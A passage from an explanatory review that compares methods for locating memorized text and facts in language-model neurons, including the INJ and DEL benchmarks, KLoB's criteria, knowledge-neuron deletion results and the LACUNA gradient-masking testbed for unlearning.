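The scores of all neurons in a layer add up to the drop in the model's probability if the whole layer's activations at that token were set to zero, so IG divides that drop among the neurons. Chang and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps and average the result over tokens. Using more steps, up to 300, gave no improvement.

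The remaining two methods come from network pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts it can do without. Slimming attaches an adjustable multiplier mᵢ, between 0 and 1, to every neuron in the model. All multipliers start at 1 and the model's own weights stay frozen. Training then lowers

ℓ + λ Σ |mᵢ|, summed over all neurons in all layers

The first term rewards reciting the sentence, the second rewards switching neurons off, and λ sets the balance between them. If a neuron's multiplier stays high, the model seems to need that neuron to recite the sentence, so A(i) = mᵢ.

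Slimming tends to leave most multipliers somewhere between 0 and 1, although in the end a neuron is either selected or not. Hard Concrete pushes the multipliers toward the two extremes by making them random during training. For each neuron it draws a number u between 0 and 1 and computes

m̂ᵢ = σ( (1/β) · [ln(u/(1 − u)) + ln mᵢ] )

m̄ᵢ = min(1, max(0, 1.2·m̂ᵢ − 0.1))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, mᵢ is the trainable value, and β controls how sharp the choice is. The second line stretches the result slightly beyond that range and cuts off the ends, so that many multipliers land on exactly 0 or exactly 1. With β = 0.5 and u = 0.5 (values chosen for easy arithmetic), a trainable value of 4 gives m̂ = 0.94 and a multiplier of 1, while a value of 0.25 gives m̂ = 0.06 and a multiplier of 0. In place of Slimming's sum of multipliers, Hard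 Concrete penalizes the expected number of neurons left switched on. The final score is A(i) = σ(ln mᵢ), which equals mᵢ/(1 + mᵢ).

The methods differ widely in running time. Chang and colleagues timed each one on a single 80-token sequence, using Pythia-6.9B and one graphics card. Activations took about 0.3 seconds, Slimming 12 seconds, Hard Concrete a minute, IG 43 minutes and Zero-Out 8.5 hours. At that rate, Zero-Out would need about 55 days for 156 sentences, and they left it out for this model.

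### Recall@k% in counts

If Γ is the set of planted neurons and Γ̂ the set that the method selects, then

Recall@k% = |Γ ∩ Γ̂| / |Γ|

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 feed-forward neurons each, or 307,200 in all, so planting a sentence in 1% of them uses 3,072 neurons. At k = 1%, a method selects 64 neurons in each layer, also 3,072 in total. Hard Concrete's recall is 29.7%, so it finds about 912 of the planted neurons, while a random selection would find about 31.

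A larger k always helps recall, but at the expense of precision, the share of selected neurons that really are planted. If r is the planting ratio, the two are related by

precision = recall × r / k

| k | Neurons selected | Recall, Hard Concrete | Planted neurons found | Found by chance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,072 | 29.7% | 912 | 31 | 29.7% |
| 2% | 6,144 | 37.1% | 1,140 | 61 | 18.6% |
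| 5% | 15,360 | 48.1% | 1,478 | 154 | 9.6% |

At k = 5%, the method has found nearly half of the planted neurons, but more than nine in ten of the neurons it selected don't hold the sentence. This would narrow down a search considerably, but deleting all the selected neurons would remove about 13,900 that don't hold the sentence.

Even a perfect ranking can't reach 100% recall when k equals the planting ratio, because the planted neurons are drawn from the whole model but the method must select the same number in every layer. In GPT-2 XL with 1% planted, one layer may have 75 planted neurons and another 55, while the method selects 64 in each. By a rough calculation, the ceiling there is about 95%. It is much lower when few neurons are planted, at about 78% for the small GPT-2 with 0.1% planted, where each layer has about three planted neurons on average and the method selects three. Slimming's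 58.9% in that setting is therefore about three quarters of the ceiling.

### What the five methods found

Each cell in the table below gives the recall when k equals the planting ratio, then the recall when k is five times as large. Random selection would score 1 / 5 in the upper four rows and 0.1 / 0.5 in the lower four.

| Planted | Model | Hard Concrete | Slimming | Zero-Out | IG | Activations |
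|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | GPT-2 | 49.5 / 87.4 | 48.1 / 80.7 | 24.9 / 53.8 | 20.5 / 49.9 | 3.0 / 13.3 |
| 1% | GPT-2 XL | 29.7 / 48.1 | 19.3 / 41.1 | 4.1 / 13.7 | 4.3 / 13.3 | 2.1 / 12.0 |
| 1% | Pythia-2.8B | 34.3 / 72.1 | 37.0 / 61.5 | 10.6 / 21.4 | 11.6 / 23.9 | 7.8 / 30.5 |
| 1% | Pythia-6.9B | 36.8 / 76.4 | 39.9 / 66.5 | – | 12.8 / 27.2 | 7.9 / 27.3 |
| 0.1% | GPT-2 | 56.4 / 93.7 | 58.9 / 94.4 | 54.1 / 90.9 | 53.5 / 84.8 | 11.1 / 51.5 |
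| 0.1% | GPT-2 XL | 47.5 / 68.0 | 35.4 / 69.5 | 14.3 / 31.9 | 13.8 / 29.7 | 7.5 / 30.6 |
| 0.1% | Pythia-2.8B | 48.5 / 86.7 | 48.3 / 73.9 | 16.5 / 26.6 | 18.0 / 30.2 | 21.6 / 52.5 |
| 0.1% | Pythia-6.9B | 46.4 / 82.3 | 48.5 / 71.0 | – | 29.3 / 39.6 | 34.0 / 59.5 |

Every method beats chance in every setting, which shows that these methods respond to where a sentence is stored. The edit-based evidence in the earlier sections could not have shown this. The margin over chance varies widely. When a sentence is planted in 1% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, Activations finds about 65 of the 3,072 planted neurons if it selects 3,072.

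The two mask methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, beat the other three in every setting. Chang and colleagues think this is because they learn to mask many neurons at the same time, while the other methods evaluate each neuron separately. Suppose, for example, that the correct next word leads its only rival by 6 points on the scale that the sigmoid turns into probabilities, and that two planted neurons contribute 4 points each. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 2 points and raises the loss by only 0.12. Removing both puts the rival ahead and raises the loss by 2.12. Zero-Out would miss this larger rise because it switches off one neuron at a time. Training a mask to switch off as many neurons as possible would soon reveal it.

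If this explanation is right, Zero-Out should do best when few neurons hold the sentence, and it does. When the sentence is planted in 0.1% of the small GPT-2's neurons, or about 37, Zero-Out scores 54.1%, close to Hard Concrete's 56.4%. At 1%, or about 369 neurons, Zero-Out falls to 24.9%, half of Hard Concrete's score.

All methods have higher recall when the sentence is planted in 0.1% of neurons than in 1%, even though chance recall is ten times lower. Chang and colleagues suggest that the sentence is more concentrated in the planted weights and so easier to find. The list of planted neurons may also contain more idle ones at 1%, which no method could be expected to find. The benchmark can't separate these two effects.

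### Whether there is one ranking

In their abstract, Chang and colleagues report "consistent rankings" of the five methods on INJ and on the deletion test mentioned earlier. They rank Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, followed by Zero-Out and IG, with Activations last.

Chang and colleagues compared the two mask methods with IG in 24 settings (four models, two planting ratios and three values of k), with a significance threshold of 0.05/24 to allow for the number of tests. Slimming was significantly better than IG in all 24 settings and Hard Concrete in 23. The exception for Hard Concrete was the small GPT-2 with 0.1% planted and k = 0.1%, where p was 0.006.

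The order within each group is much less consistent. Slimming has higher recall than Hard Concrete in 8 of the 24 settings, and they tie in one. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but not all. With 1% planted in Pythia-6.9B, Slimming leads by 39.9% to 36.8% at k = 1%, with standard errors below half a point. Most of Slimming's wins come at small values of k. It seems to be at least as good at picking its first few neurons, while Hard Concrete does better further down the list. Both are sensitive to their training settings, so the differences may partly reflect how well each was tuned.

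The paper's robustness checks reproduce one of these reversals. With sentences planted in 0.1% of the neurons in the small GPT-2, Chang and colleagues repeated the test with new random draws, and again with 328 sentences from 2021 to 2023. At k = 0.1%, Slimming led Hard Concrete by 59.6% to 57.9% with the new draws and by 59.2% to 58.3% with the new sentences. Recall hardly changed for any method, so neither the draw nor the choice of sentences matters much, at least in the smallest model.

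The case of Activations and IG is more serious because Activations has higher recall than IG in 9 of the 24 settings, including all six where the sentence was planted in 0.1% of a Pythia model's neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, with 524 planted neurons and k = 0.5%, Activations finds about 312 of them and IG about 208, although IG takes thousands of times longer to run. The claim that Activations is the worst method holds for average recall over all 24 settings, which is 22.1% for Activations and 28.7% for IG. But this average depends on the small GPT-2, where IG has much higher recall. Over the three larger models, Activations averages 23.3% and IG 20.8%.

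Researchers therefore can't conclude from INJ that IG is the better choice for locating a sentence in a larger model. The safe conclusion is that the mask methods rank highest and the order of the other methods depends on the model.

### What the test makes easier

The methods select a fixed share of neurons in every layer. The neurons for each planted sentence were drawn at random from the whole model, which puts roughly the same share in each layer, so the quota gives the methods some information about where those neurons are. Nobody knows how a fact learned in pretraining is spread over the layers, so the quota may not suit such facts.

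Chang and colleagues also tried a single ranking over the whole model, and recall was generally lower. All the methods score neurons in the bottom layers higher, so they select hardly any from the upper ones. With 0.1% planted in Pythia-6.9B and k = 0.5%, Hard Concrete's recall drops from 82.3% to 55.8%. With 1% planted in GPT-2 XL and k = 1%, Slimming's drops from 19.3% to 5.2%. A few scores rise, as one would expect where the quota had been limiting recall. Slimming's, for example, goes from 58.9% to 62.7% in the small GPT-2 with 0.1% planted. Chang and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent, and the mask methods do still perform best overall. But the single ranking is closer to the situation of someone with an ordinary model, and the methods look less effective under it.

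A method could find the planted neurons by detecting that training altered their vectors, possibly making them longer, without detecting anything about the sentence. Activations seems the most likely to do this, because the length of vᵢ is a factor in its score and training changes vᵢ directly. Training doesn't change the rows of W, so a planted neuron's activation changes only if planted neurons in earlier layers alter its input. With only 0.1% of the vectors available, each one probably has to change more, which would help explain why Activations does so much better in that version.

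One way to check would be to give the methods the same planted model with an unrelated sentence. Their recall should then fall to chance. If it didn't, they would be finding altered neurons rather than the neurons that hold the sentence. INJ has no such negative examples. Chang and colleagues explain that they don't know which neurons hold sentences from pretraining, but this check wouldn't require knowing that, since choosing the planted neurons at random guarantees that they have no special connection with the unrelated sentence.

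### How far a planted sentence resembles a learned one

Planted sentences are probably easier to find than ones learned in pretraining. Training focuses on one sentence until the model can recite it, and no later training alters the result. The weights that handle general language stay fixed, so the sentence is added to a finished model. In pretraining, a model learns to recite particular texts while it is still learning the language, so memorized text and general language ability may not be cleanly separable.

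*Memorization Sinks* (2025) partly supports this worry. It used IG and a pruning method to find the neurons behind memorized text, then removed them. IG was highly effective on "canaries", sequences inserted into the training data to test memorization, but less effective on natural text repeated in the training data. The losses on repeated and unseen text also fell together during training, which suggests that the same mechanisms served both. INJ's sentences are also natural English, but planting them in chosen neurons keeps them separate from everything else in the model.

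There are also reasons to think that planted sentences are harder to find. To learn a sentence about a virus variant, unrestricted training would presumably rely on neurons that already respond to related text, and it could change both when those neurons become active and what they add to the output. INJ forces the model to use randomly chosen neurons in every layer, whether or not they respond to related text.

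Work on entities suggests that natural storage, or at least natural access, can be much more compact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, activating the neuron for an entity at a placeholder, in a prompt that left out the entity's name, brought back the right answer within five attempts in 63.3% of 109 questions. Activating the neuron for a different entity did so in 1.8%. A single neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using several neurons raised this only to 42. If a learned fact depends on one such neuron, a method with a recall of 30% on thousands of scattered ones might find it every time or miss it every time. The INJ score doesn't settle which. (The comparison is imperfect, since INJ plants a string of words to recite, not facts about an entity.)

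This difference limits what INJ can contribute to the debate about editing. Chang and colleagues distinguish memorizing a sequence from knowing a fact, which a model should be able to express in different words. A model that recites the definition of the Gamma variant after the word "Gamma" may not be able to answer a question about it. The results apply most directly to private or copyrighted text that a model reproduces word for word, and only by analogy to facts such as the location of the Space Needle.

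INJ also covers only feed-forward neurons. This follows from the view of feed-forward layers as memories, and it keeps the comparison fair for IG and Activations, which score neurons. But reciting a text means using earlier words to predict later ones, and attention carries information between them. For this reason, *Guess or Recall?* (2025) examines only attention in its study of memorized text in Pythia models, including the two used here. INJ cannot score a method that locates memorized text in attention heads, or one that distinguishes single weights within a neuron's vector. Boglioni and colleagues plant their data at the level of single weights.

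The models are also old. The conference version of the paper dates from 2024, and its largest model has 6.9 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't predict the results. For most methods, recall is lowest in GPT-2 XL and rises again in the larger Pythia models, so we can only guess whether it would be higher or lower in current models.

New results on INJ would help and should be fairly easy to produce, since Chang and colleagues released the sentences and a script that plants them in all four models. But papers on later methods don't appear to report INJ scores. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (Suri, Anand and Bhaskar, 2025) describes INJ among earlier work but tests its own method on the opening lines of 40 well-known books. That method changes a model's activations while it generates text, without identifying the neurons responsible, so it produces no list of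 neurons to score on INJ.

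## Tests without a known location: deletion and consistency

Researchers can choose which neurons store a new sentence, but not which neurons store what a model already learned in pretraining, such as a journalist's email address or the capital of Ireland. For pretrained material, they can only check for results they would expect if a localization method were right. If a few neurons hold a text, switching them off should stop the model from reproducing that text and have little other effect. If a few neurons hold a fact, the method should identify the same neurons however the question is worded.

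### Finding texts that a model can recite

The DEL benchmark (short for "deletion"), which Chang and colleagues published alongside INJ, uses texts that a model memorized in pretraining. The training data of the Pythia models is public, so they could draw 102,400 sequences from it and look for memorized ones. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of a sequence as a prompt and compared its continuation with the next 48 tokens. A sequence had to pass three checks:

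1. When the model received the true text up to each point, it predicted at least 90% of the 48 tokens correctly.
2. When it wrote the continuation on its own, the result was within 20 characters of the true text. The measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another.
3. The true continuation had at least 16 different tokens, which rules out simple repetition.

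They removed near-duplicates and kept 505 sequences for each of the two larger Pythia models. Finding memorized sequences was harder for GPT-2 XL because OpenAI never released its training data, and a search of public text collections found fewer than ten. They therefore tested the model on texts it was likely to have memorized and collected 105 sequences, including poems, famous quotations, software licenses and the signs of the zodiac. They used five sequences from each set to tune the localization methods and the rest to test them.

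### What switching off neurons removes

For each sequence, a localization method selects k% of the feed-forward neurons in every layer. Chang and colleagues then set the activations of these neurons to zero while the model processes text, which removes their terms hᵢvᵢ from the layer's output. They leave the bottom layer intact because switching off neurons there damages the recitation of every text. At k = 0.5%, this switches off about 2,540 of the 524,288 neurons in Pythia-6.9B.

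They measure how much of the target sequence the model has forgotten as the drop in the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the true text up to each point. They measure collateral damage as the same drop on all the other memorized sequences. To check general ability, they also record perplexity on 2,048 random passages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower values mean better predictions.

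Hard Concrete had the largest effect in Pythia-6.9B. With 0.5% of neurons switched off, the model no longer correctly predicted 57.7% of the target tokens, or about 28 of 48. The other memorized sequences lost 14.7% of theirs, or about 7 of 48, and perplexity rose by 0.52 from 15.24. The model still predicted about 42% of the target tokens correctly, but not all of these predictions come from memorization, since a model never trained on the text would also predict some of its tokens from the context.

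In each cell of the table, the first number is the loss on the target in percentage points and the second is the average loss on the other memorized sequences, both at k = 0.5%.

| Neurons selected by | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | – |
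| IG | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random draw | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Every method deletes much more of the target than of the other sequences, so all five are sensitive to the particular text. IG does the least collateral damage in all three models, partly because it deletes less of the target than the mask methods do. It is fairer to compare settings that delete similar amounts of the target. In Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete at k = 0.1% lowered the target by 29.2 points and the other sequences by 3.8, while IG at k = 0.5% lowered them by 32.3 and 4.9. In Pythia-2.8B, the same two settings lowered the target by 29.0 and 30.3 points, but the other sequences fell by 3.7 points with Hard Concrete and 2.1 with IG. Hard Concrete needs far fewer neurons to delete about the same amount, but it isn't always more selective.

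Zero-Out doesn't come first even in a test that switches neurons off. This supports Chang and colleagues' explanation of its INJ results, which is that testing neurons one at a time misses their joint effect.

### Why deletion is harder to fake than an edit

The random draw in the last row hardly affected the target. By contrast, in the editing experiments of Wang and Veitch and the unlearning experiments of Lee and colleagues, training at a random location often worked as well as training at the named one. The results differ because editing allows more freedom than switching neurons off. An edit can replace a neuron's weight vector with any other vector, which in GPT-2 XL means choosing 1,600 new numbers per neuron. When switching off a neuron, the only choice is which one, and the intervention can only remove what that neuron was already contributing.

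In the toy layer from the first section, the Space Needle activates neurons 1 and 2, with weight vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the output is (3, 1) in favor of "Seattle". An edit to either neuron can make "Paris" win. But switching off neuron 2 leaves (2, 0), with "Seattle" still ahead by two points, while switching off neuron 1 leaves (1, 1), a tie. Only switching off neuron 1 removes the model's preference for "Seattle", because the preference came from that neuron.

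Chang and colleagues go further and write that successful deletion requires successful localization. This is true if "localization" means finding neurons the model needs to produce the text, but not if it means finding where the text is stored, because a deletion can also succeed by removing a neuron that only passes information along or one that keeps later layers working normally. Zero may also be an unusual value for a neuron that is nearly always active, so some of the loss could come from disturbing the layer. Researchers sometimes replace the activation with its average instead, which Chang and colleagues mention but did not try.

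If deleting the named neurons doesn't stop the model from producing the text, the model doesn't need them to produce it. They may still have held the text, since the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

### Damage to related texts

The collateral losses are hard to interpret because they aren't spread evenly. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete identified for one mailing address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses. Switching off neurons for poems, Shakespeare or Bible passages likewise affected recall of the others. The methods also failed to separate the order of the zodiac signs from the order of the planets.

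One explanation is that the methods are imprecise and select neurons used for addresses or verse in general. Another is that the model uses the same neurons to memorize related texts, in which case even a perfect method would damage those texts. Chang and colleagues found web pages that list quotations from many books and poems, so GPT-2 XL may have learned some of these texts together. They leave the question open. Collateral loss therefore can't serve as an error rate for localization, because we don't know how much of it is unavoidable, but it still matters to someone who wants to delete one address and keep the rest.

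DEL gives clearer evidence against storage in a single layer. Chang and colleagues switched off 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers of GPT-2 XL, about 300 neurons in total. Removing the same number from one layer at a time deleted much less of the target text. Even removing 1,500 neurons from one layer did less than removing 300 across all of them. The exception was the bottom layer, where the damage extended to every memorized text. If one layer held most of a text, the effect of removing nearly a quarter of that layer's neurons should have stood out. This evidence applies to texts that the model recites word for word, and a short fact may be more concentrated.

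### How well DEL and INJ agree

Chang and colleagues report the same order for deleting the target in DEL as for INJ: Hard Concrete, Slimming, Zero-Out, IG, Activations. In all six DEL comparisons (three models at two values of k), the two mask methods come first and second, and Activations comes last. The full order of five appears only in GPT-2 XL at k = 0.1%. Slimming is slightly ahead of Hard Concrete in GPT-2 XL at k = 0.5%, and IG beats Zero-Out in Pythia-2.8B at both values of k. Pythia-6.9B has no results for Zero-Out, but the other four methods keep their order there.

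The two benchmarks also rank Activations and IG differently. In INJ, Activations found more planted neurons than IG in every Pythia setting with 0.1% planted, but in DEL it deleted less of the target than IG in both Pythia models. This fits the suspicion that Activations does well in INJ partly by detecting altered weight vectors, since the neurons it picks in DEL were never trained separately on the target. Differences between the texts could also explain the reversal.

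Agreement between INJ and DEL on the mask methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two attribution methods, because INJ compares the mask methods' answers with a known location and DEL compares them with the effect of removal. The evidence isn't fully independent, since DEL and the mask methods both switch neurons off. But there would be no reason to expect a method that only exploited this overlap to find the planted neurons in INJ.

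Switching off the planted neurons in an INJ model would connect the two benchmarks more directly. This would show what DEL score a correct location gets, and how far below it the five methods score.

### KLoB's three criteria

Deletion tests one text at a time. Ju, Xing and Zeng (2023), in *KLoB*, instead propose to judge a method by how its answers relate to each other. Their benchmark has three criteria:

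- **Consistency:** the method should name the same parameters for different wordings of the same fact.
- **Relevance:** its answers for a fact and for a question that depends on that fact should be more alike than its answers for unrelated facts.
- **Unbiasedness:** its scores should be more uniform on text that contains no fact than on text that does.

The consistency part has 13,675 examples from 32 relations, with three wordings per relation. For native language, the wordings are "The native language of [X] is", "The mother tongue of [X] is" and "The language [X] speaks at hometown is". The relevance part has 9,548 examples. One pairs "Soppressata was created in the country of" with a question about the capital of that country, which can be answered only by using the fact that the sausage comes from Italy. The unbiasedness part has 25,470 strings of random words. Ju and colleagues kept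 only facts for which Llama-2-7B could give the correct answer when given eight examples.

For the first two criteria, they define the similarity of two answers, Sim, as the share of named parameters that the answers have in common. They then compare related answers with the method's answers in general:

RSim = (Sim_cand − Sim_all) / (1 − Sim_all), or 0 if this is negative

Sim_cand is the average similarity within one example, and Sim_all is the similarity to the answers for all other examples. Suppose a method names 100 neurons each time. If the answers for three wordings share 50 neurons on average, and answers for different facts share 30, then RSim = (0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.29. The subtraction is an improvement over a plain overlap score, because a method that names much the same neurons for everything can no longer pass. For unbiasedness, the score compares the standard deviations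 (SD) of the parameter scores:

RSD = 1 − SD_nonfactual / SD_factual, or 0 if this is negative

Ju and colleagues publish the data and formulas but no scores for any localization method, so KLoB has no ranking to compare with INJ's or DEL's. The paper also mistakenly repeats the templates for "is the capital of" under "is named after", and those for a company's headquarters under the country where something is located. If the dataset has the same mistakes, they affect about 7% of the consistency examples.

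A method could satisfy the criteria without finding where a fact is stored. All three wordings about a person's native language contain the person's name, and unrelated examples don't, so a method that only found neurons responding to the name would score well on consistency. It would also score well on relevance, since both Soppressata questions contain the word "Soppressata". Comparing a person's native language with the same person's occupation would help reveal this problem.

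A method can do well on unbiasedness merely because its scores are smaller for random strings than for real facts. IG divides a change in the next word's probability among the neurons, so when a random string's next word is very improbable, IG will tend to give every neuron a small score, and the standard deviation will be small as well. IG would then look unbiased whether or not the neurons it selects for real facts store those facts.

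Failing KLoB is ambiguous too, because Ju and colleagues derive its criteria from the locality hypothesis. If a method identifies different neurons for two wordings of the same fact, either the method is wrong or the model doesn't store the fact in a single place, and the KLoB result doesn't show which. Ju and colleagues nevertheless suggest using KLoB to reassess the locality hypothesis, which would require a method already known to be accurate.

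### Different neurons for different wordings

In *Knowledge Localization*, the researchers ran a consistency test of this kind and blamed the hypothesis. They used ParaRel, a dataset of reworded fill-in-the-blank questions, with three models and three localization methods, one of them IG. For each fact they computed

CS = (neurons named for at least two wordings) / (neurons named for any wording)

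This is a lenient score. If three wordings give the sets {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {c, e, f}, only c appears in all of them, but b and c both count, so CS is 2/6, or 0.33. The researchers classified facts below a fixed threshold as inconsistent:

| Model | Inconsistent, by method | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average CS, consistent facts | Average CS, inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
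| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% | 0.21–0.25 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60–61% | 55% | 0.20–0.21 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 82–85% | 77% | 0.16–0.19 | 0.03 |

(The paper calls the shares in the third column a union, but a union couldn't be smaller than any single method's share.) With a second threshold, which an algorithm chose to split the scores into two groups, the shares for all three methods together were 53%, 70% and 70%.

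These shares depend on the chosen threshold, so the averages are more informative. Even for the facts that count as consistent, at most a quarter of the neurons appear for more than one wording. The paper also reports t-statistics as high as 236 for the difference between the two groups, but these add no evidence because the researchers formed the groups by splitting the facts on the same score that the test compares.

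Low consistency could come from inaccurate methods, even if facts have fixed locations. In INJ, a sentence was planted in 1% of Pythia-6.9B's neurons, and only 12.8% of the neurons IG selected at k = 1% were among them. If IG found a fact's fixed location no more accurately than this, and its hits and errors were independent across two wordings of the fact, CS would be only about 0.01. This doesn't estimate the true noise, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and a planted sentence isn't a fact, but it shows that a score of 0.03 is compatible with a fixed location.

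The paper's deletion experiment is better evidence. The researchers set the weights of the named neurons to zero, first for the neurons from one wording and then for those from all wordings of the fact together. The results for LLaMA3-8b, where higher scores are better in the first three columns of numbers, were:

| Facts | Neurons removed | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
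|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | from one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | from one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | from all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | from all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For the inconsistent facts, removing the neurons that the methods identified worked about as well on the original wording as it did for consistent facts (0.34 against 0.28), but the effect hardly carried over to other wordings. GPT-2 showed the same pattern, with 0.50 for the original wording and 0.09 for the others. Removing irrelevant neurons should have had little effect even on the original wording, so the identified neurons evidently matter for answering a question in a particular form.

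Removing the neurons from all wordings carried over better, but it also doubled LLaMA3-8b's perplexity and ruined its answers to many unrelated questions. Some of the apparent forgetting may be general damage, and removing an equally large random set of neurons would show how much.

*Knowledge Localization* proposes replacing the locality hypothesis with query localization, in which neurons belong to a question rather than to a fact, and attention selects which of them to use. The paper supports the first half well as a claim about the neurons a model uses to answer. It doesn't settle how facts are stored, because the model could store a fact once and reach it by a different route for each wording, and a localization method might find the routes. Both accounts predict that deletion works for one wording and fails for another. The paper's editing method, which is based on query localization,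 improved erasure in LLaMA3-8b by 8% and 9% over two baselines, but the random-location controls showed that a better edit is weak evidence about storage.

To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need a fact that has a known location and that the model can express in several wordings. INJ doesn't provide this, because its models only have to recite a fixed sentence.

### When removing "knowledge neurons" helps the model

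In a small replication, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the knowledge-neuron method to 20 factual prompts in GPT-2 Small, but only to the last of the model's 12 layers, and then set the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt to zero. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, though it should have dropped if those neurons stored the fact. It rose for 17 prompts, by between 0.3 and 24.3 points, barely changed for two, and fell by 2.1 points for one.

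The lists of neurons were also much the same from prompt to prompt. Eight neurons appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons belonged to a group of 27 that Balogh had already identified as responding to general features of the text, such as how predictable it is. A random choice would have included about 0.18 of them. (Balogh notes that this comparison exaggerates the link, because both lists favor neurons with a large influence on the output.)

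His explanation is that many of these neurons push the model toward common words such as "the" and "in", so removing them lets the model produce a content word such as "Paris". The method would then have identified neurons that influence the answer rather than neurons that store it.

The ranking may have contributed to the result. IG gives a neuron a positive score if it tends to raise the probability of the answer and a negative score if it tends to lower it. The original knowledge-neuron method keeps the neurons with the highest scores. Balogh says only that he selected neurons for high causal influence, so he may have ranked them by the absolute value of their scores. If he did, the lists would include neurons that suppress the answer, and a rise after their removal would be much less surprising.

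The experiment counts strongly against the claim that these neurons store the facts. Balogh's data don't support his wider conclusions that facts reach the last layer "via attention" and that ROME changes routing rather than stored facts. The running vector that enters the last layer contains the output of eleven earlier feed-forward layers as well as attention, so the facts may come from those layers. ROME normally edits an earlier layer, which the replication didn't test. A separate experiment on 160 prompts does support the narrower point about the last layer. When Balogh added up the contributions of that layer's other neurons, the right answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capital cities.

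Other deletion results suggest that the restriction to one layer may matter. In DEL, switching off the neurons that IG identified in 47 layers of GPT-2 XL lowered the target text's score by 25.8 to 40.8 points. In *Knowledge Localization*, removing identified neurons from GPT-2 suppressed the original answer about half the time. Neither is an exact comparison, since DEL uses memorized text and a larger model, and *Knowledge Localization* uses a different set of facts. Repeating Balogh's experiment with neurons from all 12 layers, ranked by signed scores, would show whether the rise in probability comes from the knowledge-neuron method or from GPT-2 Small's last layer.

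## LACUNA: planting personal data in individual weights

LACUNA, a testbed that Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, plants email addresses, phone numbers and other personal data of invented people at known locations in a model. The model can then state these facts in answer to differently worded questions. LACUNA plants the data of 1,200 people in single weights scattered over almost the entire network, whereas INJ plants one sentence in whole neurons. LACUNA is designed to test unlearning methods. When a model stops revealing an email address, the testbed measures whether the unlearning method changed the weights that had learned the address or other weights.

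### Gradient masking

Training changes a weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if the weight increased slightly. Gradient masking sets some gradients to zero, so that a given piece of text can change only some of the weights. In LACUNA it works as follows:

1. The model reads one training example and makes its predictions with all its weights, as usual.
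2. The training program computes a gradient for every weight.
3. If the example is about an invented person, the program sets the gradients to zero everywhere except in the weights reserved for that person's group. If the example is ordinary text, it leaves all gradients as they are.
4. The program adds up the gradients from a batch of examples and updates the weights in one step.

For example, suppose the first of three weights belongs to group 1, the second to group 2 and the third to no group. A text about someone in group 1 gives the gradients (0.4, 0.3, −0.2), which the mask turns into (0.4, 0, 0). An ordinary text in the same batch gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.2). The sum is (0.5, −0.1, 0.2), so all three weights change, but the personal data affects only the first.

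Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed the general form of this technique. Training computes gradients backward, from each unit u of the network to the units v that feed into it. Gradient routing multiplies each of these steps by a factor α that depends on the training example:

∂L/∂v = Σ α(v→u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v, summed over all units u that v feeds into

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an α to 0 blocks the gradient along that path. The factor applies only in the backward pass, so it doesn't change the model's predictions for the example. Cloud and colleagues masked the activations of a few layers, whereas Boglioni and colleagues mask the gradients of individual weights.

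One experiment in *Gradient Routing* directly tested where a network stored information. A small network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Cloud and colleagues trained the top half of this code only on the digits 0 to 4, and the bottom half only on the digits 5 to 9. They then trained a separate decoder on the bottom half alone. It redrew the digits 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the bottom half held almost no information about those digits.

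They also used gradient routing to remove an ability from a small language model. They added extra neurons, routed what the model learned from stories about forests and trees into them, and deleted those neurons after training. A later variant, described in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, adds a step. It switches off the reserved weights while the model makes its predictions on a tenth of the other training examples, so the model learns to work without them. In LACUNA, by contrast, the planted weights also learn from ordinary text and the model is never trained with them switched off, so one can't expect the rest of the model to work normally after deleting them.

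### Building the planted models

The 1B model comes from the OLMo 2 family and the 7B model from OLMo 3. Both families have public pretraining data and intermediate checkpoints. Boglioni and colleagues continued pretraining each model on a mixture of 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens about the invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. The people come from PANORAMA, a collection of 9,674 synthetic profiles that repeats the same personal data across wiki-style articles, forum posts, reviews and other kinds of text.

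LACUNA divides 1,200 profiles into six groups and assigns each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. All weights are eligible except the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers. Three groups make up the forget side and three the retain side, so 15% of the eligible weights are trained on data that the model must later forget, another 15% on data that it must keep, and the remaining 70% only on ordinary text.

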